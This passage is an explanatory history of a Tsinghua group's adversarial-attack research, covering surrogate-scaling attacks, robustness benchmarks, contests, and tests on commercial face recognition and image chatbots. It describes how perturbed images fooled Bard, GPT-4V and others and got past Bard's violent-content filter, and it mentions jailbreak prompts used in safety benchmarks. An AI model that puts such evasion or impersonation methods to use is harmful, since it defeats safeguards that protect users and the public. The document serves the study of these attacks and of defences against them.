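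Researchers outside the group have since used CWA. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to test models that process both text and images. Its 100 test images come from the 2017 contest.

### Dozens of surrogates

The contest's time limit had restricted TSAIL to eight surrogate models in the non-targeted track. Liu, Chen and colleagues, including Dong and Zhu, tried up to 64 in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They focused on targeted attacks, where the contest entry had failed to transfer.

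They found that the success rate rose with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, T:

success rate = α · log T + C

In this formula, α and C are constants that depend on factors such as the target model and the chosen label. Each doubling of T therefore adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, but also doubles the number of gradient calculations. The rule can only hold over a limited range, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. For non-targeted attacks, the team had to reduce the budget to 2 to keep the rate from reaching that limit.

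Targeted attacks had become much stronger. In one comparison, images with a perturbation budget of 8 made three unseen classifiers label them "car" 58–79% of the time. In the 2017 experiments, the momentum attack had produced the chosen label on only 11–18% of images for unseen ordinary models, even with a budget six times as large. Liu and colleagues also report that adding ordinary surrogates improved the success rate against HGD by more than 70%.

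The momentum attack gained less from additional surrogates. Ordinary models' gradients point in such different directions that they nearly cancel out when many are averaged, a problem the paper calls *gradient conflict*. CWA largely avoids this by favouring directions that the gradients share. Liu and colleagues write that the conflict can completely stop the momentum attack's progress, but this seems too strong, because the attack's success rate in their own tests still rose with the number of surrogates.

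Liu and colleagues also prove that the attack's error shrinks in proportion to 1/T if the surrogates are independent random samples from all possible models. But public ImageNet classifiers share training data and often design features, and they acknowledge that the theorem does not directly explain their measurements.

They recommend more large-scale experiments instead of intricate algorithms for a few surrogates. This is a change of emphasis from the CWA paper, in which Chen, Zhang, Dong and Zhu argued that better algorithms were necessary because surrogates require so much computation.

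Recent work by others suggests that algorithms still matter a great deal. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) presents an attack on multimodal models that succeeded 60.0% of the time with one surrogate, while an older attack reached 46.2% with three. With three surrogates, the new attack reached 81.4%, so the number of surrogates also contributed.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Almost every paper on transfer attacks reports that its method beats earlier ones, but the result can depend on which models the researchers choose. Li, Guo and colleagues compared more than 30 methods on 25 models in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023). They concluded that some earlier evaluations had compared methods unfairly or considered too few surrogate and target models.

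*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) concludes that researchers often overestimate transfer because they have mostly tested it between convolutional networks, which process images in similar ways. When the study tested 12 attacks on 18 models of four types, the ranking of the attacks changed, and no adversarial example fooled all the popular models. This criticism applies more to the 2019 smoothing paper, whose surrogates and targets were all convolutional networks, than to the CWA paper, whose 31 targets included several transformers.

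Diverse inputs became a common addition to other attacks, but whether they help can depend on the surrogate. The attack in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) achieved its best average success rate, 63.2%, when combined with them. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) added diverse inputs to ten attacks and found that they helped nine on an ordinary surrogate but harmed all ten on an adversarially trained one. It then trained a series of ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, and found that even the weakest training made diverse inputs harmful. The setback for smoothing in the CWA experiments fits this pattern, although *The Scissors Effect* did not test smoothing.

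Attacks are also hard to compare when they use different numbers of surrogates, especially if each added surrogate raises the success rate. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that its attack succeeded on 54.3% of images against one commercial model, and an older attack on 22.4%. But the new attack uses five surrogates by default and the older one three, so the better method may account for only part of the difference. Papers also report different counts for the same attack. This one lists five surrogates for MPCAttack, while *One Attack to Fool Them All* lists six.

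## Benchmarks and contests the group built

Members of the winning team entered two more contests in 2018, published a large benchmark of attacks and defences in 2019, and were running their own contests by 2021. Their tests corrected several faults in the 2017 scoring, but the field's standard tests became AutoAttack and RobustBench, which other researchers built. Since 2024 the group has also published benchmarks for large models that work with images and video.

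### The 2020 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020, Dong, Fu and colleagues tested many attacks on many defences under the same conditions. They complained that researchers usually tried a new defence against only a few attacks and reported a single number, such as its accuracy at one perturbation budget. As an example of that measure, they cited the report on the 2017 contest, which Dong, Pang and Zhu had co-written with Kurakin and others. The citation is a more direct link between the benchmark and the contest than their dates are, although Dong, Fu and colleagues don't say that the contest prompted their work.

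The benchmark covers four levels of attacker knowledge:

| Level | What the attacker can use | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, including how the defence works | FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, DeepFool, C&W |
| Transfer | The training data, for building a surrogate | FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, diverse inputs |
| Score-based | The probabilities that the target returns | ZOO, NES, SPSA, NATTACK |
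| Decision-based | Only the label that the target returns | Boundary, Evolutionary |

DeepFool and C&W look for the smallest change that fools the target model. ZOO, NES and SPSA estimate the gradient from the target's outputs, while NATTACK learns a probability distribution of harmful changes. The two decision-based attacks start from an image that the target already mislabels and move it towards the original while keeping it mislabelled.

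The paper counts 15 attacks, but three methods appear at two levels and are counted twice, so there are 12 different methods. The group developed two of them, the momentum attack from 2017 and the evolutionary attack, which Dong had used in a 2018 contest.

The 16 models are split evenly between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each half includes one undefended model, leaving 14 with defences. Dong and colleagues tested them on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. If a defence masked its gradient, they adapted the white-box attacks to get around the masking.

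Dong and colleagues did not test HGD, the team's winning defence. They cite it as a defence that transforms the input, but represent that category with JPEG compression and a method that reduces the number of colour levels. Neither lack of access nor the fact that researchers had already broken HGD explains the omission, since its code and trained models were public and Dong and colleagues deliberately included other broken defences. They did test random resizing and padding, the method behind the contest's second-placed defence.

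### Robustness curves

In place of a single score, the benchmark draws two curves for each pairing of an attack and a defence. One shows accuracy as the perturbation budget grows. To draw it, the program finds the smallest budget ε_i at which the attack fools the model on image i, and then counts the images that need more than a given budget:

Acc(ε) = (1/N) · Σ_i 1{ε_i > ε}

If the model mislabels an image without any attack, ε_i is 0. Suppose five images have smallest budgets of 0, 3, 6, 10 and 20. The model's accuracy is then 80% on the unaltered images, 60% at a budget of 4 and 40% at a budget of 8.

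The other curve shows accuracy at a fixed budget as the attacker takes more steps or sends more queries. Dong and colleagues describe two defences that an attack reduces to 0% accuracy, one after ten steps and the other after 100. Their worst-case scores are equal, but the second defence takes ten times as many steps to break.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. ADP, which Pang, Zhu and colleagues had proposed, combines three networks and trains them to make different mistakes.

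| Defence | Unaltered images | FGSM, one step | I-FGSM, 20 steps | NES (queries) | NATTACK (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Convex (certified) | 66.3% | 36.6% | 34.3% | 44.0% | 33.1% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
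| ADP | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

The paper's first main finding is that two defences can swap rank when the attack's settings change. Standard adversarial training beats TRADES by 2.4 points on unaltered images, but TRADES leads by 8.5 points under the 20-step attack at a budget of 8. Dong and colleagues report that in white-box tests TRADES is still ahead at a budget of about 13 but behind at about 38. The reversal at 38 probably matters little in practice, since both models were trained for a budget of 8, but standard training's lead on unaltered images matters to anyone who mostly expects ordinary images.

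The number of attack steps can change the ranking of the defences even more. ADP ties with standard adversarial training and beats the certified defence by 19 points against one-step FGSM, but falls 22 points behind the certified defence when the attack takes 20 steps. NATTACK reduces ADP's accuracy to 2.4% without using the model's gradient, which suggests that the gradient is partly masked or that 20 steps were too few.

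Second, adversarially trained models were the most robust. They were also the most robust when the benchmark limited the total length of the change to an image, although most of them had been trained against a limit on the change to each pixel. On ImageNet, Cihang Xie's feature denoising was the best defence against white-box attacks.

Randomised defences resist query-based attacks well. RSE kept 79.7% accuracy against NES but only 23.5% against the white-box attack. Its outputs vary at random, which makes the attacker's estimate of the gradient unreliable. This protection may not last, since NATTACK reduced RSE's accuracy to 48.6%. Dong and colleagues suggest developing query-based attacks that can cope with randomness.

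In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests, the 2017 momentum attack and diverse inputs transferred no better than the plain iterative attack, although both helped on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues suggest that the plain attack overfits its surrogate more on large images. But they also used adversarially trained surrogates on CIFAR-10 and an ordinary ResNet-152 on ImageNet. Later work found that diverse inputs can reduce transfer from an adversarially trained surrogate, so the choice of surrogate may explain part of the difference.

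In an appendix, the paper criticises DeepSec, a similar platform from 2019, for testing defences with adversarial examples made against undefended models and for averaging each defence's results. Liao and colleagues had tested HGD with such examples, and the 2017 contest had scored it by averaging. The appendix takes both criticisms from an earlier paper by Carlini and doesn't mention HGD, but the group had by then accepted the standards under which its winning defence failed.

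### From RealSafe to ARES

The group wrote its own software for these experiments. Existing packages such as CleverHans and Foolbox each had fewer than ten of the 15 attacks, most of them white-box, and could not plot the two curves. They also lacked the defences' original trained models, so researchers had to rebuild each defence and might make mistakes.

Dong, Fu and colleagues call the platform RealSafe in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, their slides for the 2020 conference. RealAI also uses that name for a commercial product. The open platform worked with TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two major programming frameworks of the time, and came with 11 attacks and 16 trained models. By October 2021 the group was calling it ARES.

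Tsinghua University describes ARES as the first comprehensive benchmark of robustness for deep learning models. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as comprehensive, since the 2020 ARES paper discusses DeepSec as similar work.

The group's larger 2023 study, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, keeps the robustness curves and adds natural changes to the images. Its adversarial tests use three white-box attacks, including AutoAttack, and five black-box attacks, including the 2017 momentum attack and the group's 2019 smoothing attack. All five black-box attacks rely on transfer, so the study provides less evidence than the 2020 benchmark about attackers who can query the target.

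### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks and counts an image as safe only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that fools the model. The fourth searches at random using only the model's outputs, so it can succeed even when the gradient is masked. Researchers can run all four without tuning anything.

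*RobustBench* (2020) uses AutoAttack to rank defences on a public leaderboard. Its entry restrictions are meant to keep out defences that merely obstruct gradient-based attacks. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, since a fixed set of attacks cannot account for every defence.

The paper criticises the Tsinghua benchmark by name. It counts only five CIFAR-10 defences in the benchmark, says that some of the best defences and attacks are missing, and notes that in a few cases the benchmark reported higher robustness than the defences' original papers. The count is a little harsh because it leaves out ImageNet and the general-purpose defences. The last criticism is more serious because higher robustness than in the original papers suggests that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. Dong and colleagues had used the same attack settings for every defence and left the tuning to future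 work.

The two designs catch different errors. With RobustBench, a reader can quickly see whether a new defence beats the old ones under a strong, standard test. But it ranks models by accuracy at a single budget, so it would not reveal that TRADES and standard adversarial training swap places as the budget changes. It also gives little information about how well a defence works against an attacker who can only send queries. The Tsinghua curves show both, but they give no overall ranking. They also treat each attack separately, so if two attacks fool a model on different images, neither curve shows how few images the model still classifies correctly under both.

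The Tsinghua group soon adopted the rival tool, AutoAttack, too. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), by Pang, Dong, Zhu and two colleagues, mentions the robustness curves but evaluates models mainly with projected gradient descent and AutoAttack. The paper compares many training settings, and a single number is easier to put in a table than a curve.

AutoAttack seems to be close to the strongest possible attack on adversarially trained models. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) presents a stronger attack, which its inventors had entered in the group's 2021 contest. On five leading CIFAR-10 defences, it lowered accuracy by 0.06 to 0.10 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, for example to 65.78% instead of 65.88%. The greater benefit was speed, since it needed about a sixth as many gradient calculations as AutoAttack.

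*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a different objection, that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect. On CIFAR-10, simple detectors missed at most 7% of them, but 41–55% of those made by DeepFool and C&W. An attacker who wants to avoid detection might therefore prefer an attack that looks weaker on the leaderboard. The ranking may be a poor guide to a complete system that also screens its inputs, though this does not undermine AutoAttack as a measure of how a classifier alone performs within a given perturbation budget.

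### Two more contests as entrants

In 2018 TSAIL won a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The contest was part of CAAD, a follow-up series to the 2017 competition. According to an account on Alibaba Cloud, six invited teams attacked each other's classifiers while defending their own. The attacks were targeted, and the teams could neither inspect nor query their opponents' models.

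TSAIL again used momentum and attacked several ordinary classifiers together. Winning under these rules might suggest progress, because the team had seen no transfer in its targeted attacks in 2017. However, the account gives no success rates, and beating five other teams is weaker evidence than coming first among dozens.

The account also describes two of the lab's newer defences, which change how the classifier learns instead of using a denoiser. One trains the classifier to spread any probability it doesn't assign to the correct class evenly over the wrong ones, which makes adversarial examples easier to detect. The other pushes the classes as far apart as possible in the network's final layer, so that the centres of three classes, for example, form an equilateral triangle.

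The lab also entered contests in other subjects. The account lists a first prize in Kaggle's 2017 Data Science Bowl and a win in a 2018 contest for programs that play a shooting game. Given this habit, the lab might well have entered more adversarial contests even if it had lost the first one.

The other 2018 event was the NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, organised by Brendel and colleagues. Its rules differed from those of 2017 in several ways:

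- An attack could send each model up to 1,000 queries per image, but saw only the label that came back.
- There was no fixed perturbation budget. Attacks tried to find the smallest change that worked, and defences tried to make that change as large as possible.
- For each image, a defence's score used the best of the top five attacks, and the final score was the median over all images.
- Entries met the current top five opponents throughout the contest, so both sides could keep adapting.

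The contest used 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes and received more than 3,000 submissions. Shuyu Cheng and Dong came second in the untargeted track with the evolutionary attack. The attack starts with an image made to fool a public baseline model, then makes random changes and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original without restoring the correct label.

Random search is slow in an image with 12,288 values. Cheng and Dong therefore drew random noise on a grid of 10 by 10 pixels, which has only 300 values. They enlarged the noise to 40 by 40 pixels and placed it over the centre of the image, where the main object usually is. The attack also made larger changes in directions that had worked before.

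The 2017 contest also influenced people who had not won it. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, from another institution, used smooth noise and placed second in the targeted track the following year. They had noticed that the 2017 winners used denoisers and random transformations, and reasoned that such defences remove fine detail, so coarse noise should get through.

Robustness research at Tsinghua extended beyond the 2017 winners. Three people from the university who had not been on the 2017 team came second in the defence track with adversarial training. The winner of that track used TRADES, which then became one of the strongest models in the Tsinghua benchmark.

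### The contests the group organised

In 2021, TSAIL and Alibaba's security group organised a white-box attack contest on the ARES platform, alongside a workshop at CVPR. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021) write in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* that they wanted stronger attacks so that researchers could measure robustness more reliably. The organisers included Dong, Pang and Zhu, but not Liao, Liang or Hu.

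More than 1,600 teams first attacked 15 known models, and the best 100 then attacked another 15 that the organisers kept secret. Teams could use gradients in their attacks but could not tailor an attack to a particular secret model. The final ranking used 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8, and 10,000 from ImageNet, with a budget of 4. An attack's score was the share of images that the models mislabelled, averaged over the 15 models.

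The top six scores lay between 50.887% and 51.104%, a gap of about 22 images per model. The third-placed team, S3L, attributes the small gap to the images. In its tests, about half were easy to attack and about 40% were nearly impossible, so only the remaining 10% separated the teams.

The rules also allowed an average of no more than 100 gradient calculations per image, so it helped to give up early on images where an attack was unlikely to succeed. S3L first attacked each image with a larger budget, such as twice the permitted one. If that failed, the program dropped the image and used its remaining steps on others. The winning team, green hand, also skipped images that looked difficult. These methods reduce the computation a test needs, but they do less to find each model's worst case, which was the stated aim.

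The choice of models further limits what the result shows. The contest tested attacks only on adversarially trained models, because these have usable gradients and no randomness. Seven of the 15 secret models came from papers by Dong, Pang and their colleagues in the organisers' own group.

A sister contest, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021), removed the limit on how much entrants could change an image. Five annotators decided by majority vote whether each final image still showed the same thing, and also rated its quality. An image earned points only if it passed that vote and fooled the hidden target model, and better-looking images earned more.

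The winner, AdvRandom, combined the 2017 momentum attack with diverse inputs and the Tsinghua group's gradient smoothing. It tried budgets from 4 to 64 and stopped at the first one that fooled a separate set of eight models, which kept the changes small. Four years after the first contest, the momentum attack was still part of a winning entry. The runner-up team included Xiao Yang, a co-author of the 2020 benchmark.

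Both events belonged to a series called the AI Security Challengers Program. *Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a more applied competition, with tracks for deepfakes, autonomous driving and face recognition. RealAI and Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence organised that competition with a Beijing laboratory and a Chinese agency that responds to cyberattacks on industrial systems.

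The clearest break with the 2017 scoring came in a contest for defenders. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Competition on robust deep learning*, set out its rule:

Score(ε) = (1/N) · Σ_i min_a 1{f(a(x_i)) = y_i}

Score = ¼ · [Score(0) + Score(2) + Score(4) + Score(8)]

Because the formula takes the minimum, an image counts only if the model f labels it correctly under every attack a. Carlini and colleagues had recommended this in 2019. Score(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images. A defence that always failed against one attack would have lost very little in the 2017 competition, but here it would score zero at every budget where that attack worked.

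The rule matters a lot for HGD, which would score about 19% because its accuracy was about 75% on unaltered photographs and 0% under the white-box attacks of 2018.

| Rule | 2017 contest | 2021 white-box contest | Robust deep learning contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Attackers and defenders | Attackers | Defenders |
| Access to the defence | None | Gradients | Gradients, mainly |
| Budgets | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 8 (CIFAR-10), 4 (ImageNet) | 0, 2, 4, 8 |
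| Combining attacks or defences | Average | Average | Worst attack on each image |
| Main resource limit | 500 seconds per 100 images | 100 gradient calculations per image | 350 million parameters |
| Hidden from entrants | Test images, opponents | Final set of models | Private test images |

As in 2017, the organisers tested entries on material the teams had not seen and reduced each entry to a single score. A single score is convenient for a contest but fits poorly with the 2020 paper's strong advice to use robustness curves. In the defence contest, a model that does well at perturbation size 0 and badly at size 8 can tie with one that does the reverse.

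The scoring rule also influenced the models. Dong, Liu and colleagues found that training at a budget of 8 improved results at 8 but hurt accuracy on unaltered images and at a budget of 2, so they trained their own best model at 4, which gave a better balance under the rule.

In the final round each team could also submit a dataset, and the organisers drew the test images from all the submitted datasets. The contest banned defences that hide their gradients, because the organisers could not automatically design an adaptive attack for each one. The ban prevented misleading scores, but it also excluded defences that were robust in ways the standard attacks could not measure.

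### Fixed benchmarks and live contests

A fixed benchmark applies the same attacks to every defence, so its results are comparable across years and other researchers can repeat them. But developers can fit a defence to those attacks, and *RobustBench* warns that some attacks may already have overfitted to a few public models that researchers test repeatedly.

In a live contest, rivals have a reason to find whatever the organisers overlooked. In 2017, one attack fooled HGD on most images, although HGD had done well in its inventors' tests. But a contest's result depends on who enters, and attackers stop looking for weaknesses once it ends.

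*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest with no end date. Attackers would have full access to each defence, and a defence would win the main prize only after surviving for several months. The paper describes this format as a departure from the 2017 contest. Attackers would have time to study a defence, which they did not have in 2017, but having human judges check the images would make a long contest expensive.

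After its 2021 contest, the Tsinghua group built a public benchmark that combined the contest's top five attacks with three standard ones. The contest entries made the benchmark's set of attacks stronger, and the group let anyone upload new attacks and defences.

In August 2017, before the Google contest had a winner, Brendel and two colleagues started a continuously running benchmark that accepted submitted attacks. They evidently saw the need for better tests without having won a contest, which weakens the case that winning led the Tsinghua group to build its own.

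### Benchmarks for large models

In 2024 the group extended its testing to multimodal large language models, which take both text and images as input. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests more than 20 of these models on 32 tasks. Dong, Zhu and other researchers from Tsinghua and RealAI worked on it.

Its 2025 successor, MultiTrust-X, appears in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). It measures five aspects of trustworthiness:

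| Aspect | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Errors caused by the model's own limits or by misleading input |
| Robustness | Consistency under unfamiliar or altered inputs, including adversarial ones |
| Safety | Avoidance of toxic or harmful output |
| Fairness | Absence of unfair results that disadvantage a group of users |
| Privacy | Protection of personal data from unauthorised requests |

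The 2017 contest dealt only with resistance to adversarial images, which is now just part of one aspect of the benchmark. The other aspects have no close equivalent there. Their results depend more on the benchmark's definitions than an image classifier's right or wrong answers do, because someone has to decide what counts as harmful or unfair.

*T2VSafetyBench* (2024), which Tsinghua University lists among Dong's main works, tests models that turn text into video. It covers 12 aspects of safety, including risks that arise from how a video unfolds over time. The harmful prompts come from real users, language models and *jailbreaks* (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). No model was best in every aspect, and the results showed a trade-off between safety and usability.

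GPT-4 assessed the videos, and its judgements generally agreed well with those of human reviewers. Using a language model makes it practical to test many videos, but the model's mistakes can affect the results.

A newer benchmark, *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), covers video models that take a starting image as well as a text prompt. A prompt and image that each look harmless may be harmful together, so text-only tests can miss the problem. The benchmark has 392 pairs of prompts and starting frames. Tests of five models again showed a trade-off, this time between safety and video quality.

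## Tests on commercial products and the company RealAI

Between 2019 and 2023, members of the Tsinghua group and their company, RealAI, fooled three kinds of commercial product: an online face comparison service, the face unlock on 19 Android phones, and four chatbots that accept images. The tests showed that attacks developed on laboratory models could work on products the attackers couldn't inspect. The tests were too small to show how often such attacks would succeed in general, and RealAI sells protection against them. The company has since expanded into detecting synthetic media and making language models safer.

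### Face recognition that answers only yes or no

Many face recognition systems give outsiders only a yes-or-no answer on whether two photographs show the same person. Attacks that estimate gradients from the target's scores cannot work with that answer alone. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced an attack that needs nothing more.

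They studied two goals. In an *impersonation* attack, the attacker alters a photograph so that the system takes the person in it for a chosen victim. In a *dodging* attack, the system only has to stop recognising the person, which could also protect people from excessive surveillance. For impersonation, the attacker wants the smallest change that still produces a match:

minimise ‖x* − x‖² subject to f(x*, v) = match

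Here x is the attacker's photograph, x* is the altered version, v is a photograph of the victim, and f is the system's answer.

The team used the same kind of evolutionary search as Cheng and Dong's entry in the 2018 NeurIPS contest. The search starts from the victim's photograph, which the system accepts, and keeps only random changes that bring the image closer to the attacker's photograph while the system still matches it to the victim. It is called "evolutionary" because each step makes one altered copy of the image and keeps the better of the two.

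A face image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. Dong and colleagues prove that the chance of a random change being useful shrinks at least as fast as the inverse square of the number of values. The program therefore also moves the image towards the attacker's photograph at every step and, as in the contest, searches for changes in a coarser version of the image.

The team tested three face recognition models, using 500 pairs of photographs for each goal. The table shows impersonation results for ArcFace, generally the hardest of the three to fool. The figures are root-mean-square changes per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, converted from the paper's mean square errors. Boundary, Optimization and NES are earlier attacks by other researchers.

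| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 36.1 | 24.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Optimization | 32.3 | 21.3 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| NES, labels only | 77.8 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 23.0 |
| Evolutionary | 12.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

With 100,000 queries, the older Boundary attack does nearly as well, so the new method's main benefit is that it needs fewer queries. This matters because, as Dong's thesis points out, a service may charge for each query or notice a suspicious number of them. In one of the paper's examples, 2,000 queries were enough to produce a change that people could not see.

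The commercial trial was much smaller. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, offered a service that compared two uploaded photographs and returned a similarity score. The team treated any score above 90 as a match, chose ten pairs of photographs of different people, and allowed up to 10,000 queries per pair. The typical change needed was 12.9 for the evolutionary attack, 32.6 for Boundary and 33.3 for Optimization. NES did not produce a working image within the query limit.

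The trial's useful measure is how visible the change to the photograph is. Its success rate isn't meaningful, because a search that starts from an accepted photograph and keeps only accepted versions will always end with one. After the same number of queries, the change was about eight times as large on Tencent's service as on ArcFace, so the commercial system was considerably harder to fool discreetly. The team chose the threshold of 90 itself, and a customer who set a higher one would have been better protected. The attack is purely digital, so it would not by itself get past a system that takes its own picture.

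Tencent knew it was being tested. Dong did most of the work as an intern at Tencent AI Lab, where three of the co-authors worked. The internship is also a simpler explanation than the 2017 contest for the choice of face recognition, because the contest was about labelling general photographs.

### Glasses that unlocked phones

RealAI's phone test used real cameras. Kang (January 2021) reported in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* that the company computed a pattern from a photograph of the phone's owner, and that a tester wore the printed pattern on a pair of glasses.

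RealAI tested 20 phones: an iPhone 11 and 19 Android phones from the five leading Chinese brands. The Android phones ranged from cheap models to flagships, one of them only about a month old. All 19 unlocked within 15 minutes, although Kang's wording doesn't make clear whether that was the time for each phone or for all of them. The iPhone did not unlock. The glasses also passed face checks in about a dozen apps, including some government and finance apps, and a tester opened a bank account online in the owner's name.

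Other researchers had made patterned glasses before RealAI. In 2019, Dong and colleagues criticised these earlier versions as unrealistic because the attacker needed full knowledge of the face recognition model. RealAI presumably lacked that knowledge for the 19 commercial phones it tested. It probably relied on transfer from surrogate models, since phones usually ask for a passcode after a few failed attempts, which rules out thousands of queries. If so, the test is closer to the problem TSAIL faced in 2017 than the Tencent trial is.

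A more serious gap is that Kang gives no results for a plain photograph or for glasses with an ordinary picture of the owner's eyes, so nobody can tell how much of the success came from the adversarial pattern and how much from poor face recognition. Some phones will unlock for an ordinary printed photograph. Axworthy's *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo* describes tests by the British consumer organisation Which? in which this worked on new phones from Motorola, Nokia, Samsung and other brands. Those tests began in August 2022 and covered different phones, so they don't show that RealAI's 19 were equally weak.

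The iPhone 11 probably resisted because it measures the depth of a face with infrared light, which a flat print does not reproduce. One iPhone is weak evidence, but later consumer tests had similar results. Speight, in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, reports that many new phones still fail tests at Which?, except for iPhones, recent Google Pixels and a few "Pro" Android models.

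### Images that mislead chatbots

In 2023 the group turned to chatbots that could describe pictures. For *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered 100 photographs from the 2017 contest's dataset and asked the chatbots to describe them. They changed each pixel value by at most 16, the contest's maximum.

A chatbot of this kind usually has an *image encoder*, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a language model, which writes an answer based on those numbers. The team used three public encoders as surrogates and combined its own common weakness attack with another group's method to push the numbers for the altered image as far as possible from those for the original. A second approach, altering images to make open chatbots produce a chosen false sentence, fooled Bard on only 10% of images. Dong and colleagues suggest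 that encoders resemble one another more than language models do, so attacks on encoders transfer better.

An attack counted as successful only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, not just the colour, number or background. Bard described a panda's face as a woman's, for example, and Baidu's ERNIE Bot mistook a cup of coffee for a watch.

| Chatbot | Main object wrong | Refused the image | Answered without that mistake | Main object wrong, unaltered images |
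|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | 22% | 5% | 73% | 0% |
| Microsoft's Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 44% | 2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 55% | 0% |
| Baidu's ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% | 14% | 4% |

Dong and colleagues call Bard the most robust of the four. The attack succeeded on only four fewer images against Bard than against Bing Chat, which on its own would be weak support. Counting refusals strengthens the case, because Bing Chat rejected 30 of the altered images after detecting noise in them. Bard answered without the serious mistake on 73 images, compared with 44 for Bing Chat. A refusal is a nuisance for someone who wants a description, but it may be the right response for a system that has to act on the image.

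The team also attacked two filters that Bard applied to images: a face filter that blocked pictures of people, and another that blocked violent, bloody or pornographic ones. The attack got 36 of 100 images past the second filter. Against the face filter, it succeeded with only 4% of images in one collection and 8% in another. Doubling the budget raised these rates to 7% and 38%. The paper describes both filters as "easily evaded", which is too strong for the face filter at the normal budget.

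### Did OpenAI use the work to test o1?

According to Tsinghua University's page on Dong, this line of work was the first to break commercial multimodal models, and OpenAI used it to evaluate the robustness of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

The second claim is correct, though the page makes the connection sound broader than it was. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers asked whether a model becomes harder to fool when it spends more computation on reasoning. They tested a version of o1 that accepts images on the 100 altered pictures from the Bard study, the originals, and a collection of naturally confusing photographs. The model had to choose the right label for each. Its accuracy on the altered pictures rose consistently as it reasoned for longer.

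This was one of many experiments, most of which used text, such as arithmetic problems with misleading instructions inserted, harmful requests and web pages with hidden commands. Zaremba and colleagues also note that nobody had adapted the pictures to o1, so the experiment tested its resistance to attacks transferred from other models, not to an attacker targeting o1 itself. Accuracy rose on the unaltered pictures too, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition in general.

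The Tsinghua page links the claim to the 2017 momentum method, but OpenAI used the pictures from 2023. The methods are related, because the common weakness attack also keeps a running total of past movements. The photographs also came from the 2017 contest, though that connects them to the contest itself rather than to TSAIL's victory.

The claim to be first is harder to settle. *How Good is Google Bard's Visual Understanding?* (July 2023) had already tested Bard on four groups of adversarial samples, and Bard failed on all of them. Dong and colleagues ran a much larger test, so "first systematic test" would be safer. The page also lists GPT-4o and Gemini as the broken models, but Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4V and Bard.

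Later work has narrowed OpenAI's general finding. Wu, Xiang and colleagues found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) that longer reasoning also protects smaller open models, but makes them less robust if the attacker can see the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust, and recommends training on attacked data first. Adversarial training therefore still has a role for models that reason.

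### How much the tests prove

A single success proves that a weakness exists, so testing ten pairs of photographs or 20 phones can be enough to show one. Estimating a success rate takes many more cases. The Bard result of 22 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 31%. One comparison in the Bard study used only 20 images. Attacks using one surrogate encoder fooled Bard on at most one image, attacks using two encoders on two or three images, and the attack using all three on four images. These results fit the group's other evidence that more surrogates help, but they would prove little on their own.

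Companies also change their products without notice. Dong and colleagues report testing the July version of Bard between September 10 and 15, 2023, and GPT-4V on October 13. Google has since renamed Bard and replaced the models behind it, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Kang doesn't name the Android phone models, so that test is hard to repeat even for someone who owns old phones.

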